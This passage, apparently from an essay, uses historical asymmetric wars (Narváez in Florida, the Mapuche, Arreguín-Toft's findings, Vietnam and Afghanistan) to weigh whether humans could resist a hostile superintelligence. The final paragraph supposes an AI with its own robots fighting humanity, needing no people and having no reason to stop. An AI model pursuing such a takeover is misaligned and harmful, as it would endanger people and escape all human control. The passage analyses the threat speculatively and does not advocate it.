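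His three cases are all successes, however. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards into Florida with the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, and only four of them reached Mexico. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback and remained independent until the 1880s. They had time to copy their enemy's best weapon because the Spanish never managed to bring enough force against them at once.

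Weaker sides have done well more recently, too. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. The stronger side won about seven in ten of them, but fewer than half of those since 1950. He found that the weaker side did best when it fought in a way its opponent wasn't prepared for, such as using guerrillas against an army trained for open battle. North Vietnam and the Taliban outlasted the United States this way.

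Humans fighting a superintelligence could hide and wait, but they might not be able to outlast it. The United States could leave Vietnam and Afghanistan without endangering its survival, and its voters grew tired of the wars. A superintelligence would have no voters, and it might have nowhere to withdraw to and no reason to stop. American forces also needed local people to accept the government they backed, whereas an AI with its own robots might not need people at all. If it still needed them to run its power stations and factories, they could strike or sabotage its equipment, as people under occupation have done.
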